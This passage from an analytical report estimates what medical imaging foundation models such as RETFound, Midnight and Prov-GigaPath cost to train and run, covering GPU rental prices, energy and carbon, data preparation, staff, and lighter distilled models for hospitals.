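Location affects water and carbon differently. For a second data centre, in Iowa, Morrison and colleagues used a carbon intensity only 6% higher than in Texas but a water loss 2.4 times as high, at 3.10 litres per kilowatt-hour. A low-carbon grid can also lose a lot of water if it relies on hydropower, because water evaporates from reservoirs. Morrison and colleagues argue that water policy should focus on cooling systems and power generation rather than on AI programs themselves. That seems right for reducing the water used per kilowatt-hour, although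 running fewer trials would save water anywhere.

### Preparing and storing data

Developers also use computing to prepare training data. The DINOv3 team started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They grouped similar images using embeddings from DINOv2, then drew a balanced selection of 1.7 billion. They also searched the pool for images resembling those in selected research datasets. The DINOv3 paper gives no separate cost for these steps.

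A data preparation figure is available for Olmo 3, whose developers used about 4.9 million GPU hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate and filter training text. Morrison and colleagues estimate that this produced 675 tonnes of carbon emissions, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from the final training runs. The estimate is approximate because their inputs give 675 tonnes only with the overheads and carbon intensity of the Texas data centre, and Frontier is in Tennessee. The GPU hours are also not comparable with H100 hours, because each Frontier chip counts as two GPUs that draw about 200 watts each.

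Storage is harder to assign to a particular model because one dataset may serve thousands of users. Wilson and colleagues studied about 550,000 datasets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. They estimate that storing the site's own copies has used about one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of electricity, roughly a seventh of the electricity implied by DINOv3's project total.

Wilson and colleagues estimate that storing the copies users keep takes more than 2,000 GWh. They assume that users store one download in ten for three months. They consider this conservative, but the estimate is directly proportional to both numbers, and they had no direct measurements of how long people keep their copies. The figure for the site's own storage is more certain. Neither figure shows how much storage a typical medical model needs.

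### Which of these costs keep researchers out

Research groups aren't billed separately for the environmental harm from embodied emissions and water use, but they do need access to GPUs for trials and data preparation. A university with 64 H100s could repeat DINOv3's final run in 40 days if it used them as efficiently as Meta did. Nine million GPU hours would occupy the same machines for 16 years. *Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) argues that this need for repeated runs favours a few organisations with large resources.

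A university wouldn't have to repeat everything Meta did, because Siméoni and colleagues have published their method, including the remedy for the loss of detail. But it would still need to run trials. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that build on ideas from larger competitors, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If the university needed 5.6 hours in total for each hour of the final run, as the Olmo 3 team did, its 40 days would become more than seven months.

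The chest X-ray project is closer to what a medical group might attempt, since it began with a released model. On four GPUs, the final run's 920 GPU-hours would take about ten days, while the full 12,240 would take more than four months. Much of that time went into developing a new method, so a hospital that only wanted to apply it could skip many of the trials. The complete code and settings provided with *Who Needs Labels?* should help, but the laboratory's policy prevents it from sharing the trained weights, so anyone who wants the adapted model has to repeat the final run.

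A group with just enough computing for one run also takes a greater risk than a group with enough for several. If the run fails, the group has no computing left for a second attempt. If the result is poor, it can't tell whether the idea or the settings were at fault. Schuetz and colleagues warn that limited resources may have kept some of their own models from reaching their best performance.

The barrier is much lower when each run is small. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes training a model to check X-ray reports. One training run took 13 to 17 GPU hours. The main study, including pilots, took about 280 GPU hours on NVIDIA A6000s and 37 on other types, around 20 times as much as a single run. That ratio is higher than Olmo 3's, but the A6000 work amounted to about four days on the three GPUs that each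 run used.

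## What medical imaging models cost to train

The standard way to price a training run is to work out what it would cost to rent the same GPUs for the same time:

cost = GPU hours × price per GPU hour

The result is the cost of repeating the run, which may differ from what the developers paid. Meta owns its GPUs, and some academic groups and start-ups get theirs free. Rental prices are still useful for comparing models because they are public and include the hardware, electricity, cooling and the provider's profit.

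### The price of a GPU hour

Renting an H100 from a specialist GPU company cost about $2.75 an hour in October 2026, according to an index of transactions reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53.

Large cloud companies charge more for an H100. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists a price of $5.97 an hour for one reserved and paid for in advance at Amazon Web Services. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts the full range at about $2 to $12 an hour. A hospital that allows only one large cloud company to hold its patient data may therefore pay more than twice the market price for the same chip.

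An hour on the older A100 costs about half as much as an hour on an H100. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists hourly prices of $1.35 to $1.38 for an A100 and $2.73 for an H100. The H100 can still be cheaper for a given job because it finishes sooner. At those prices, 100 A100 hours cost up to $138, while the 32 to 41 H100 hours that might replace them cost $87 to $112.

The average price of an H100 hour fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. But the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI companies and to more expensive memory chips, which delayed new servers. When it looked for 64 H100s or the similar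 H200s, half the providers it asked had none left, so a university with enough money for a training run could still have had trouble finding the GPUs.

The calculations below use $2.50 for an H100 hour and $1.25 for an A100 hour. The H100 price is slightly below the October 2026 index and within the $2.10 to $2.70 range that SemiAnalysis gives for one-year contracts in April 2026. Costs are proportional to the price, so they double for a group that pays $5 for an H100 hour.

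### Buying the hardware

Buying GPUs means making a large upfront payment instead of paying by the hour. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) puts one H100 at $25,000 to $35,000, not including a server. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) gives $200,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight. That is exactly eight times GMI Cloud's price range for a single GPU, so it seems to leave out the cost of the rest of the server, and the lower end is probably too low.

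Suppose a university pays $300,000 for an eight-GPU server and keeps it for four years. Each GPU hour uses about 1.1 kWh, including power for the rest of the server and the cooling. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about 13 cents. The cost of an hour of useful work then depends on how busy the server is.

| Share of the time in use | Hardware, per GPU hour used | Hardware and electricity |
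|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.07 | $1.20 |
| 50% | $2.14 | $2.27 |
| 25% | $4.28 | $4.41 |

On these assumptions, owning is cheaper than renting at $2.50 if the GPUs are busy more than about 45% of the time. The calculation excludes repairs, space and staff. Adding a quarter of an administrator's $120,000 annual cost raises the threshold to 63%.

GMI Cloud recommends renting unless a group will use more than 10,000 GPU hours a month for several years. An eight-GPU server supplies at most about 5,800 GPU hours a month, so by that rule buying just one would never be worthwhile. GMI Cloud rents out GPUs, which gives it a reason to set the threshold high. A busy department could reasonably buy one server, but renting usually makes more sense for a group with a single project. Training RETFound, the retinal model from Moorfields Eye Hospital, took two weeks on eight GPUs, or about 1% of a server's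 four-year life.

### The bill for each model

The table prices each run at $1.25 or $2.50 an hour, depending on the chip. The carbon column uses the same formula and assumptions as the published DINOv3 estimate. The last two rows are general vision models, for comparison.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training images | Hardware | GPU hours | Cost | CO2 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
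| RETFound (retina) | 2023 | 303 million | 904,170 photographs | 8 A100s, 14 days | 2,688 | $3,400 | 0.46 tonnes |
| DERETFound (retina) | by 2025 | about 303 million | 150,786 photographs, plus synthetic images | A100s | 3,912 | $4,900 | 0.66 tonnes |
| Midnight-12k (pathology) | 2025 | 1.1 billion | 12,000 slides | 32 H100s, 14 days | 10,752 | $26,900 | 3.2 tonnes |
| Prov-GigaPath (pathology), slide encoder only | 2024 | not given | 171,189 slides | 64 A100s, 2 days | 3,072 | $3,800 | 0.52 tonnes |
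| Prov-GigaPath, tile encoder | 2024 | 1.1 billion | 1.38 billion tiles | not given | not given | unknown | unknown |
| H-optimus-1 (pathology) | 2025 | 1.1 billion | over 1 million slides | H100s, at least in part | not given | unknown | unknown |
| DINOv2 (general) | 2023 | 1.1 billion | 142 million images | A100s | 22,016 | $27,500 | 3.7 tonnes |
| DINOv3 (general) | 2025 | 6.7 billion | 1.7 billion images | 256 H100s, 10 days | 61,440 | $153,600 | 18 tonnes |

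Every medical training run with a known cost was cheaper than DINOv3's final run, and the eye models cost less to train than many hospitals would spend on a workstation. These figures cover only the final runs, however, and depend on details that differ between models.

### RETFound and DERETFound

Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data*, estimate that training RETFound cost about $10,000, three times the figure in the table. Both figures are based on 112 A100 days, but theirs uses a higher price of $3.75 per GPU per hour. They got this price by rounding the AWS rate for a machine with eight A100s down from $32.77 an hour to $30. They describe their prices as rough, and made the estimate to compare RETFound with their own much cheaper model, RETFound-Green.

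The number of GPU hours is also uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues trained two versions of RETFound, one on photographs and one on cross-sectional scans. They report using eight A100s on Google Cloud for two weeks, which may cover both versions or only one. If each version took two weeks, training the pair cost $6,700.

For comparison, they also pretrained a network from random weights for each type of image and tried four other methods of self-supervised learning. In all, they pretrained at least eight networks on retinal images. If each took two weeks on eight GPUs, the total cost would be about $27,000 at the table's price, not counting any failed runs.

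Adapting RETFound costs almost nothing by comparison. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 images in about 1.2 hours on a single T4, a GPU much less powerful than an A100. Even at the H100 price, that time would cost $3.

DERETFound's developers wanted to reach similar results with fewer patient images. They used about 151,000 public photographs and trained a second program, an image generator, to produce more than a million synthetic ones. Engelmann and Bernabeu break down the 163 A100 days as follows:

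- about 2 days to train the image generator
- about 113 days to generate the synthetic images
- 48 days to train DERETFound itself

Generating images therefore took more than two-thirds of the computing. The whole process needed about 45% more GPU time than RETFound and would cost $14,670 at Engelmann and Bernabeu's price.

### Midnight and the cost of its starting point

Midnight is a family of pathology models from Kaiko.AI, a company in Zurich. Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues (2025), in *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data*, report using 32 H100s for a million training steps but do not say how long this took. The figure of 14 days comes from Sophont, a medical AI company, whose *How to Train a State-of-the-Art Pathology Foundation Model with $1.6k* describes OpenMidnight, a cheaper replication of the work. Sophont thanks Karasikov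 for answering questions about Midnight, so the figure may well be first-hand.

The $26,900 covers one model trained on 12,000 public slides. Karasikov and colleagues trained a second on those slides plus 80,000 more from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, then trained it further on larger images using 48 GPUs. They also trained two other full-size networks, one on 100 million fixed tiles and one on about a thousand slides. They report results for the latter after half the usual number of steps. If the other full-size runs were completed, the total is equivalent to about 3.5 runs, or $94,000. That excludes the extra training on larger images and a dozen smaller test networks.

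These costs also exclude earlier training that someone else paid for. Midnight started from the weights of DINOv2, whose final run cost slightly more than Midnight's at the table's prices. *DINOv2* (2023) estimates that the whole project used around 200,000 GPU days, which would cost about $6 million. RETFound and DERETFound also started from other researchers' networks.

Kaiko.AI's $26,900 excludes what Meta spent on DINOv2. It is a fair estimate for a group that can download DINOv2, but it would understate the cost of creating such a model from scratch.

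### Models with incomplete figures

Prov-GigaPath, a pathology model from Microsoft, the University of Washington and the US health network Providence, has a tile encoder and a slide encoder that combines the tile embeddings. *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data* (Xu, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) reports that the slide encoder took 3,072 A100 hours to train. It gives no GPU hours for the tile encoder, which processed 1.38 billion tiles.

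Midnight's network is about the same size as Prov-GigaPath's tile encoder, so its training speed can be used to estimate the missing figure. Midnight processed 384 million tiles in 10,752 H100 hours. If Prov-GigaPath's tile encoder saw each tile once, training it at that rate would take about 39,000 H100 hours and cost $97,000. At Sophont's rate, which was about four times as fast, it would cost $24,000. Even the lower estimate is six times the cost of the slide encoder, so the published 3,072 hours, which cover only the slide encoder, greatly understate the cost of the whole model.

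Xu and colleagues also used ordinary processors to find the tissue on each slide, adjust the magnification and cut out the tiles. This took about 157 hours on up to 200 machines with 32 cores each, or up to a million core hours. At an assumed 3 cents per core hour, preparing the slides would have cost up to $30,000, nearly eight times as much as training the slide encoder.

Bioptimus, the company behind H-optimus-1, announced the model without giving its GPU hours. It trained on slides from more than 800,000 patients and did some of the computing on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, under a grant. The announcement compares the model with three other large pathology models:

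- Virchow2, with 632 million parameters and 3.1 million slides
- UNI2-h, with 681 million parameters and more than 350,000 slides
- H-optimus-0, with 1.1 billion parameters and more than 500,000 slides

The comparison includes no computing figures. The number of slides can't replace those figures, because developers choose how many tiles to take from each slide and how often to reuse each tile. Midnight-12k used 384 million tiles from its 12,000 slides, an average of 32,000 per slide.

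The available radiology figures come from different kinds of research projects. *Who Needs Labels?* describes adapting DINOv3 to chest X-rays, which at the H100 price would cost $2,300 for the final run and $30,600 in total. The many models and tests in the fMRI scaling study would cost about $25,900 at the same price. These amounts would halve at the A100 price. Pretraining a large radiology model from random weights could cost much more, particularly for three-dimensional scans.

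### DINOv3 at the same price

At $2.50 per GPU hour, DINOv3's final run would cost $153,600, and the whole project, at about 9 million GPU hours, would cost $22.5 million. Siméoni and colleagues did not report these amounts, which are calculated by assuming that Meta rented H100s for every hour and got no discount for a very large order. At the AWS price of $5.97 an hour, the final run would cost $367,000 and the project nearly $54 million.

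Meta's actual cost per hour was probably lower, since the company buys GPUs in bulk and keeps them in use. But Meta could have used the GPU hours it spent on DINOv3 for other work, and the rental price is a reasonable measure of their value.

A well-funded university department could afford the $153,600 but not the $22.5 million. If a group needed as many trials per hour of final training as the Olmo 3 team did, it would spend about $860,000.

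### Checking RETFound's carbon figure

Engelmann and Bernabeu compare RETFound's training emissions to burning 81 kg of coal. Burning a kilogram of coal releases about 2 kg of CO2, so this is roughly 162 kg, which agrees with the 161 kg of CO2 equivalent they give elsewhere. The standard formula gives a much higher figure:

2,688 GPU hours × 0.4 kW × 1.1 × 0.385 kg = 455 kg

Engelmann and Bernabeu used an online calculator and selected the AWS data centres in northern California as a rough midpoint between the United Kingdom and China, where the models' developers worked. They do not list the values behind the result, but 250 watts per GPU, a carbon intensity of 0.24 kg per kilowatt-hour and no allowance for cooling reproduce it almost exactly. If the calculator used those values, they explain the whole gap.

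| Assumption | Probable calculator value | Standard formula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power per A100 | 0.25 kW | 0.4 kW | 1.6 |
| PUE | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Carbon intensity, kg per kWh | 0.24 | 0.385 | 1.6 |
| Emissions from 2,688 GPU hours | 161 kg | 455 kg | 2.8 |

The power value is probably too low. NVIDIA sold a 250-watt A100 that fits an ordinary server slot, but large machines with eight A100s normally contain the 400-watt version. Using 400 watts and adding 10% for cooling, while keeping the Californian grid, gives 284 kg. The remaining difference comes from the choice of grid, and the right choice depends on which Google data centre Zhou and colleagues used.

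Engelmann and Bernabeu applied the same method to all three eye models, so the low power value has little effect on their comparison. It also makes little practical difference, because even 455 kg is about what an average US home's electricity emits in a month.

### Staff

A rental price covers the machines but not the people who write the software, prepare the data and interpret the results. *DINO-MX* (Gokmen and Bumgardner, 2025) cites an estimate that computer hardware makes up about half the cost of developing the largest AI models, and researchers and engineers make up 30% to 50%. That estimate concerns models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, which cost $78 million to $191 million for a single training run. It is a poor guide to medical models because their computing costs are thousands of times lower, while their staff costs don't fall by nearly as much.

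Assuming that one person's work costs $10,000 a month, including overheads, a month of it costs roughly as much as 4,000 H100 hours or 8,000 A100 hours. On that basis, RETFound's final run cost as much as about ten days of one person's work, and the paper has 17 named authors. Midnight's 3.5 full-size runs cost as much as a little over nine months of one person's work. Its paper has eight authors, so their work cost more than those runs if they spent an average of more than five weeks each on the project.

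For DINOv3, computing probably cost more than staff. The $22.5 million computing cost would pay for nearly 190 years of one person's work at the assumed rate, or more than 60 years if Meta's researchers cost three times as much.

### Obtaining, cleaning and storing the images

Pathology has a cost that radiology and eye care mostly avoid, because laboratories have to scan glass slides before a computer can use them. Midnight-12k's computing bill was $2.24 for each of its 12,000 slides. If scanning a slide costs more than that, including the labour of fetching and loading it, digitising the collection would cost more than training the model. At an assumed $5 per slide, digitising H-optimus-1's million slides would cost $5 million, enough to rent H100s for more than 30 final training runs of DINOv3.

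Developers may not have to pay for scanning themselves. Kaiko.AI trained Midnight-12k on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection, so it did not have to scan them. Some hospitals also scan slides for routine diagnosis, and reusing those images costs much less than scanning glass slides.

Retinal photographs and radiology scans are already digital, but hospitals still have to find them, remove identifying details, and get approval to use them, and buying more GPUs doesn't speed up that work. Most of RETFound's images came from the records of 37,401 patients with diabetes, collected over 22 years. Zhou and colleagues tested its predictions of heart disease and stroke on another collection of eye records, which researchers had linked to hospital admissions across England.

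Checking collections this large by hand is expensive. Spending one second on each of RETFound's 904,170 photographs would take 251 hours. At $10,000 for a 160-hour month, that would cost about $15,700, more than four times the computing bill for the final run.

Developers therefore automate most of the cleaning. Karasikov and colleagues kept a tile only if at least 60% of its pixels fell within set ranges of colour and brightness, which removed uninformative areas such as fat. Xu and colleagues had to clean 17,383 pathology reports that contained the names of patients, doctors and hospitals. They edited four typical reports by hand and gave them to the language model GPT-3.5 as examples for cleaning the rest.

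Storage costs depend heavily on the type of image. Assuming, in round numbers, that a slide takes up one gigabyte and secure storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, Prov-GigaPath's 171,189 slides would cost about $3,400 a month to store. After five weeks, storage would have cost more than training the slide encoder. At one megabyte each, RETFound's photographs would cost less than $20 a month to store.

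Computing is most likely to be the largest expense for a group that uses public images, has few staff and runs many experiments. A hospital that builds its own slide collection will probably spend more on data and people. DERETFound shows how a group can spend money on computing instead of data collection. At $1.25 per A100 hour, its synthetic images cost about $3,400 to generate, or at most a third of a cent each. Few hospitals could collect and prepare real patient photographs that cheaply, although synthetic images are only useful if what the model learns from them applies to patients.

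## The cost of running the models after training

Developers pretrain a model once, but a hospital that uses it has to process every new slide or scan. Running a trained model on new data, which researchers call inference, takes very little electricity for one case. Over enough cases, the total exceeds the electricity used for training. The two are equal at this point:

break-even number of cases = training energy ÷ energy per case

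### When inference overtakes training

Lan, Strauch and colleagues (2024), in *Ecologically sustainable benchmarking of AI models for histopathology*, measured both quantities for five models that classify kidney tissue. Adapting Prov-GigaPath, one of the five, took 42.6 kWh, and running it on one slide took 0.63 watt-hours (Wh):

42,625 Wh ÷ 0.63 Wh = about 68,000 slides

The European Union had about 90,000 kidney cancer cases in 2019. A model used on one slide from each of these patients would break even in nine months. The other four models break even at 53,000 to 140,000 slides.

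The 42.6 kWh covers only adaptation. Lan and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained a classifier on top of it, with 300 passes through 1,000 slides. This used 0.14 Wh per slide per pass, less than a quarter of the inference figure, although training involves at least as much arithmetic. Inference probably uses more electricity because handling slides one at a time leaves the GPU partly idle, so a laboratory may save electricity by running a day's slides together.

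Including pretraining moves the break-even point much further away. If Prov-GigaPath's tile encoder took about 39,000 H100 hours to train, as Midnight's training speed suggests, it used about 30 MWh by the standard formula. That is enough energy to process 48 million slides at 0.63 Wh each. But Lan and colleagues' figure of 0.63 Wh is for a slide with 1,000 tiles, and many slides have far more. The slides in *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (Neidlinger, Lenz and colleagues, 2025) averaged about 18,000 tiles. If energy rises in proportion to the number of tiles, each of these slides takes about 11 Wh and the break-even point falls to 2.6 million slides.

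A hospital processing 3,000 slides a day would take nearly two and a half years to reach that number, and ten such hospitals together would take three months. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (Cai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses this daily load as typical of a large referral hospital.

Running an encoder on eye photographs takes very little electricity, because it processes each one as a single small image. RETFound's pretraining used about 1,180 kWh by the standard formula. Cai and colleagues' results for Virchow2, a pathology encoder twice RETFound's size, imply about 0.0007 Wh per tile on a consumer graphics card. At that rate, RETFound would have to process about 1.7 billion photographs to use as much electricity as its pretraining did. Leaving the computer on would matter more, because an idle machine drawing an assumed 50 watts would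 use that much in under three years.

Few comparable measurements exist for radiology. A systematic review, *Evaluating the environmental sustainability of AI in radiology*, found only six studies that measured energy or emissions, and all six tested algorithms designed to be efficient.

### A smaller model for prostate biopsies

A hospital may not need a foundation model for a task with plenty of labelled data. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models*, compared two foundation models with a task-specific model for diagnosing and grading prostate cancer. They used over 100,000 biopsy cores (thin cylinders of tissue taken with a needle) from 7,342 patients at 15 sites in 11 countries, and describe the study as the largest validation of AI for this task.

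The same team describes the models in *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry* (Blilie, Mulliqi and colleagues, 2025). The team left the encoders of the foundation models, UNI and Virchow2, unchanged and trained only the layers that combine tile embeddings into a grade. The task-specific model used a compact encoder, EfficientNet-V2-S, and the team trained the whole network on the prostate slides.

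The foundation models performed better when there was little labelled data, but with enough data the task-specific model caught up and in some cases did better. According to a second-hand summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the foundation models had the advantage when 1% to 15% of the training data was used. Extensive training on prostate slides also greatly reduced serious grading errors, mistakes on difficult tissue and differences between scanners. A laboratory that wants clinical accuracy therefore still needs many labelled slides, even if it starts from a foundation model.

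The foundation models used up to 35 times as much energy as the task-specific model. In their abstract, Mulliqi and colleagues report this as a single ratio, without separating training from prediction. Tizhoosh (2025), in *Beyond the Failures*, interprets it as the extra energy needed to reach comparable diagnostic performance, not as a comparison with the energy used once for pretraining. Prediction probably accounts for much of the gap, because a large encoder uses more energy on every tile, whereas leaving it unchanged reduces the energy needed for training. OwnYourAI attributes the maximum ratio to Virchow2 and puts UNI at about 11 times.

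The comparison may have put the foundation models at a disadvantage, because their encoders could not adjust to prostate tissue, while the task-specific encoder could. Tizhoosh argues that fine-tuning a large pathology encoder on the few hundred or few thousand slides typical of clinical research often makes it less accurate, but that argument is weaker for a collection as large as this one.

The team also made 30 predictions for each slide by running ten versions of each model on three altered copies of the slide. Each task-specific version has its own encoder, but the ten classifiers built on UNI can share one set of embeddings. If the team reran the foundation encoder for every version, sharing embeddings could cut the encoder's energy use by up to a factor of ten.

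A hospital can also reuse embeddings for other questions about the same slide. If the foundation model uses 35 times as much energy as a task-specific model, and we ignore the small amount the classifiers use, the hospital would need to ask about 35 questions per slide before the foundation model used less energy than separate task-specific models. That seems unlikely for a routine prostate biopsy, but a research group searching for hundreds of genetic markers could easily ask that many.

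Other work supports the finding that small networks can compete if developers train them fully. *Revisiting End-to-End Learning with Slide-level Supervision in Computational Pathology* (2025) tested ResNets, small networks pretrained on everyday photographs. A ResNet with its encoder left unchanged was 12% less accurate than UNI at grading cancer. When the researchers trained the encoder and classifier together, ResNets matched the foundation models and beat them on several difficult datasets. *HistoEncoder* describes a small foundation model pretrained on 48 million tiles of prostate tissue alone. It performed about as well as much larger models trained on many cancers.

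### Combining accuracy and emissions in one score

Lan and colleagues used their measurements to develop ESPer, short for "environmentally sustainable performance", which combines a model's diagnostic performance and its emissions in one number. They tested five architectures on distinguishing three types of kidney cancer in 289 patients and on sorting 173 transplant biopsies into normal tissue, rejection, and viral or other disease. All the test patients came from a hospital whose cases they had not used for training.

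The score for a single use of a model is:

ESPer = performance² ÷ e^(w × relative emissions)

Performance can be any measure between 0 and 1, and Lan and colleagues mainly used AUROC. Squaring performance rewards highly accurate models. Relative emissions run from 0 for the model that emits least to 1 for the one that emits most. Lan and colleagues set the weight, w, which controls how much emissions count, to 1 throughout.

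The AUROC values below are approximate, worked back from the published scores.

| Model | CO2 equivalent per slide | Kidney cancer: AUROC | Kidney cancer: ESPer | Transplant: AUROC | Transplant: ESPer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 0.046 g | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| CLAM | 0.048 g | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Vision transformer | 0.065 g | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.073 g | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
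| Prov-GigaPath | 0.229 g | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Prov-GigaPath was about as good as CLAM at identifying kidney cancers, and it beat two of the other models on transplants. But it had the highest emissions, so the formula divided its squared AUROC by e (about 2.7). The test may also have understated its ability, because Lan and colleagues pooled its results for individual tiles instead of using its slide encoder.

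A model's penalty depends on which other models are in the comparison. The penalty always divides the highest emitter's score by 2.7, whether that model emits five times as much as the lowest emitter or 5% more. If Lan and colleagues had left out Prov-GigaPath, InceptionV3 would have been the highest emitter, and its kidney cancer score would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.28 without any change in the model.

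The choice of weight also changes the ranking, although TransMIL comes first at any weight because it had the highest AUROC and the lowest emissions on both tasks. Prov-GigaPath ranks above the vision transformer and InceptionV3 for kidney cancer if the weight is below about 0.23, but ranks last if the weight is 1.

The right weight depends on how much diagnostic performance someone would give up to reduce emissions, so no measurement can determine it. Lan and colleagues leave that choice to users and accept in *Towards Sustainable Benchmarking in AI for Digital Pathology* that performance may have to come first in some clinical situations.

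A weight of 1 seems far too high for most diagnoses, given an estimate they cite that every 4,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent causes one additional death by 2100. Prov-GigaPath emitted 0.18 g more per slide than TransMIL, so it would take about 24 billion slides to cause one more death, or 1.3 billion if each slide had 18,000 tiles instead of 1,000. If a model with Prov-GigaPath's emissions saved even a few more lives per billion slides than TransMIL, it would be worth using by this measure. ESPer is more useful for choosing the lower-emission model when accuracy is nearly equal.

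Lan and colleagues also designed a version for long-term use, which adds the emissions from adapting a model to those from all its expected uses. In their transplant projection, the vision transformer took more energy to adapt than InceptionV3 but less to run, so it overtook InceptionV3 after four years.

### Smaller encoders and fewer tiles

Developers can make a foundation model cheaper to run by shrinking its encoder, by passing fewer tiles through it, or both.

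Microsoft and its partners shrank Prov-GigaPath by distillation, the method Meta used to make DINOv3's smaller versions. Usuyama, Valanarasu and colleagues (2026), in *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash*, trained a tile encoder with 22 million parameters to copy the original, which has about a billion. On a large brain tumour slide, GigaPath-Flash needs about a fiftieth as much computation as the original. Its average score on two tests was 97% of the original's.

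The loss was larger than that average on the harder test, which was to sort brain tumours into 30 types. Balanced accuracy, which gives every type equal importance, fell from 74.1% to 70.5%, so the average error rate rose by about a seventh. On prostate grading, agreement with the reference grades fell only from 0.965 to 0.947. Usuyama and colleagues ran each test once. The fiftyfold saving is in arithmetic, and the savings in time and electricity may differ. Microsoft's *GigaPath-Flash and GigaTIME-Flash* describes the models as research tools that nobody has validated for clinical use.

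Cai and colleagues combined both approaches in LitePath. They distilled three large pathology models into one with 22.5 million parameters, including those of a small network that chooses tiles. Every tile goes through the first layer of the encoder, and only the most promising go through the rest. In the speed test, LitePath selected 1,000 of 30,000 tiles.

LitePath ran on a $249 computer rated at 25 watts. Cai and colleagues report that processing 3,000 slides this way would use 0.36 kWh, 171 times less than Virchow2 would use on consumer graphics cards. Both figures match the device's rated power multiplied by the running time, so they appear to be calculated rather than measured. The running times are based on tests with artificial slides and exclude opening real files and finding the tissue.

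Across 37 patient groups, LitePath kept 99.7% of Virchow2's average AUROC and did better than Virchow2 in 17. It also predicted survival slightly better on average. Its main drawback is that it is less general, because developers must train the tile selector separately for each task. A hospital with a new question can't reuse stored embeddings if the relevant tiles never went through the whole encoder. The tests covered only lung, breast, stomach and bowel cancers.

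Distillation uses energy, but a busy hospital could soon save as much by running the distilled model. At Cai and colleagues' measured speed, running Virchow2 once on all 190 million tiles used to develop LitePath would take about 130 kWh. A hospital with 3,000 slides a day would save that much in just over two days. Even if the full process took 50 times as much energy, the hospital would save that amount in under four months.

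EAGLE, developed by Neidlinger and colleagues, keeps a large encoder, Virchow2, but runs it on only 25 tiles per slide. A lighter model first scans the whole slide at low magnification, and a second ranks the tiles to select the top 25. The models took 2.27 seconds per slide, compared with 16 minutes for Prov-GigaPath at higher magnification. Over 31 tasks, EAGLE's average AUROC was 0.742, slightly above the 0.723 of a standard method that used Virchow2 on all the tiles.

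Reading fewer tiles can help because many show healthy tissue, pen marks or other distractions. But EAGLE can miss a small feature if the lighter model doesn't select the tile that contains it. Neidlinger and colleagues expect weaker results when the answer depends on a very specific area, such as a blood vessel that cancer has invaded, or when a tumour contains several different types of tissue. They also caution that EAGLE's average accuracy may not be high enough to replace standard clinical tests.

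The number of tiles a model needs varies with the task, so a fixed number like 25 will not suit every diagnosis. *ADMIL* (2026), which describes another way of skipping tiles, measures how many embeddings each task needs to match a model that processes the whole slide.

### A hospital with one workstation

The table shows how many slides a single GPU could process in 24 hours. The slides in the LitePath and Virchow2 tests had 30,000 tiles, while those in the other tests averaged about 18,000.

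| Model | GPU | Time per slide | Slides in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prov-GigaPath | L40 | 16 minutes | 90 |
| Virchow2 | RTX 3090 | 3.5 minutes | 410 |
| LitePath | Jetson, $249 | 17 seconds | 5,000 |
| LitePath | RTX 3090 | 5.6 seconds | 15,500 |
| EAGLE | L40 | 2.3 seconds | 38,000 |

A small hospital with 100 slides a day could process them overnight with Virchow2, which would take about six hours on one graphics card. Prov-GigaPath would fall slightly behind. EAGLE or LitePath could give results while the pathologist was still looking at the slide, although opening the files would probably take longer than running the model.

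A hospital with 3,000 slides a day would need eight RTX 3090s to run Virchow2 but only one to run LitePath. Electricity would be a minor expense in either case, since even Virchow2 would use only about 61 kWh a day, which costs $7.40 at 12 cents per kilowatt-hour. The smaller models save the hospital more on buying and maintaining equipment than on electricity.

A hospital that sends its slides to an outside computing service doesn't have to buy GPUs, but it needs a fast connection. At an assumed upload speed of 20 megabits per second, a one-gigabyte slide takes nearly seven minutes to send, so 100 slides would take 11 hours. Running a small encoder locally and sending only the embeddings would be faster. GigaPath-Flash produces 384 numbers per tile, or about 14 megabytes for a slide with 18,000 tiles, which would take six seconds to send. If the hospital also trained and ran its classifier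 locally, it would need the connection only to download the model.

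## Whether larger training runs make better medical models

The cost of the largest training runs keeps people out of medical AI research only if those runs produce better medical models. A clinic with a single graphics card is at little disadvantage if a model that cost $25 to train can grade eye disease as well as one that cost thousands. But if accuracy keeps rising with spending, especially for rare diseases, only the richest groups will be able to build the most accurate models.

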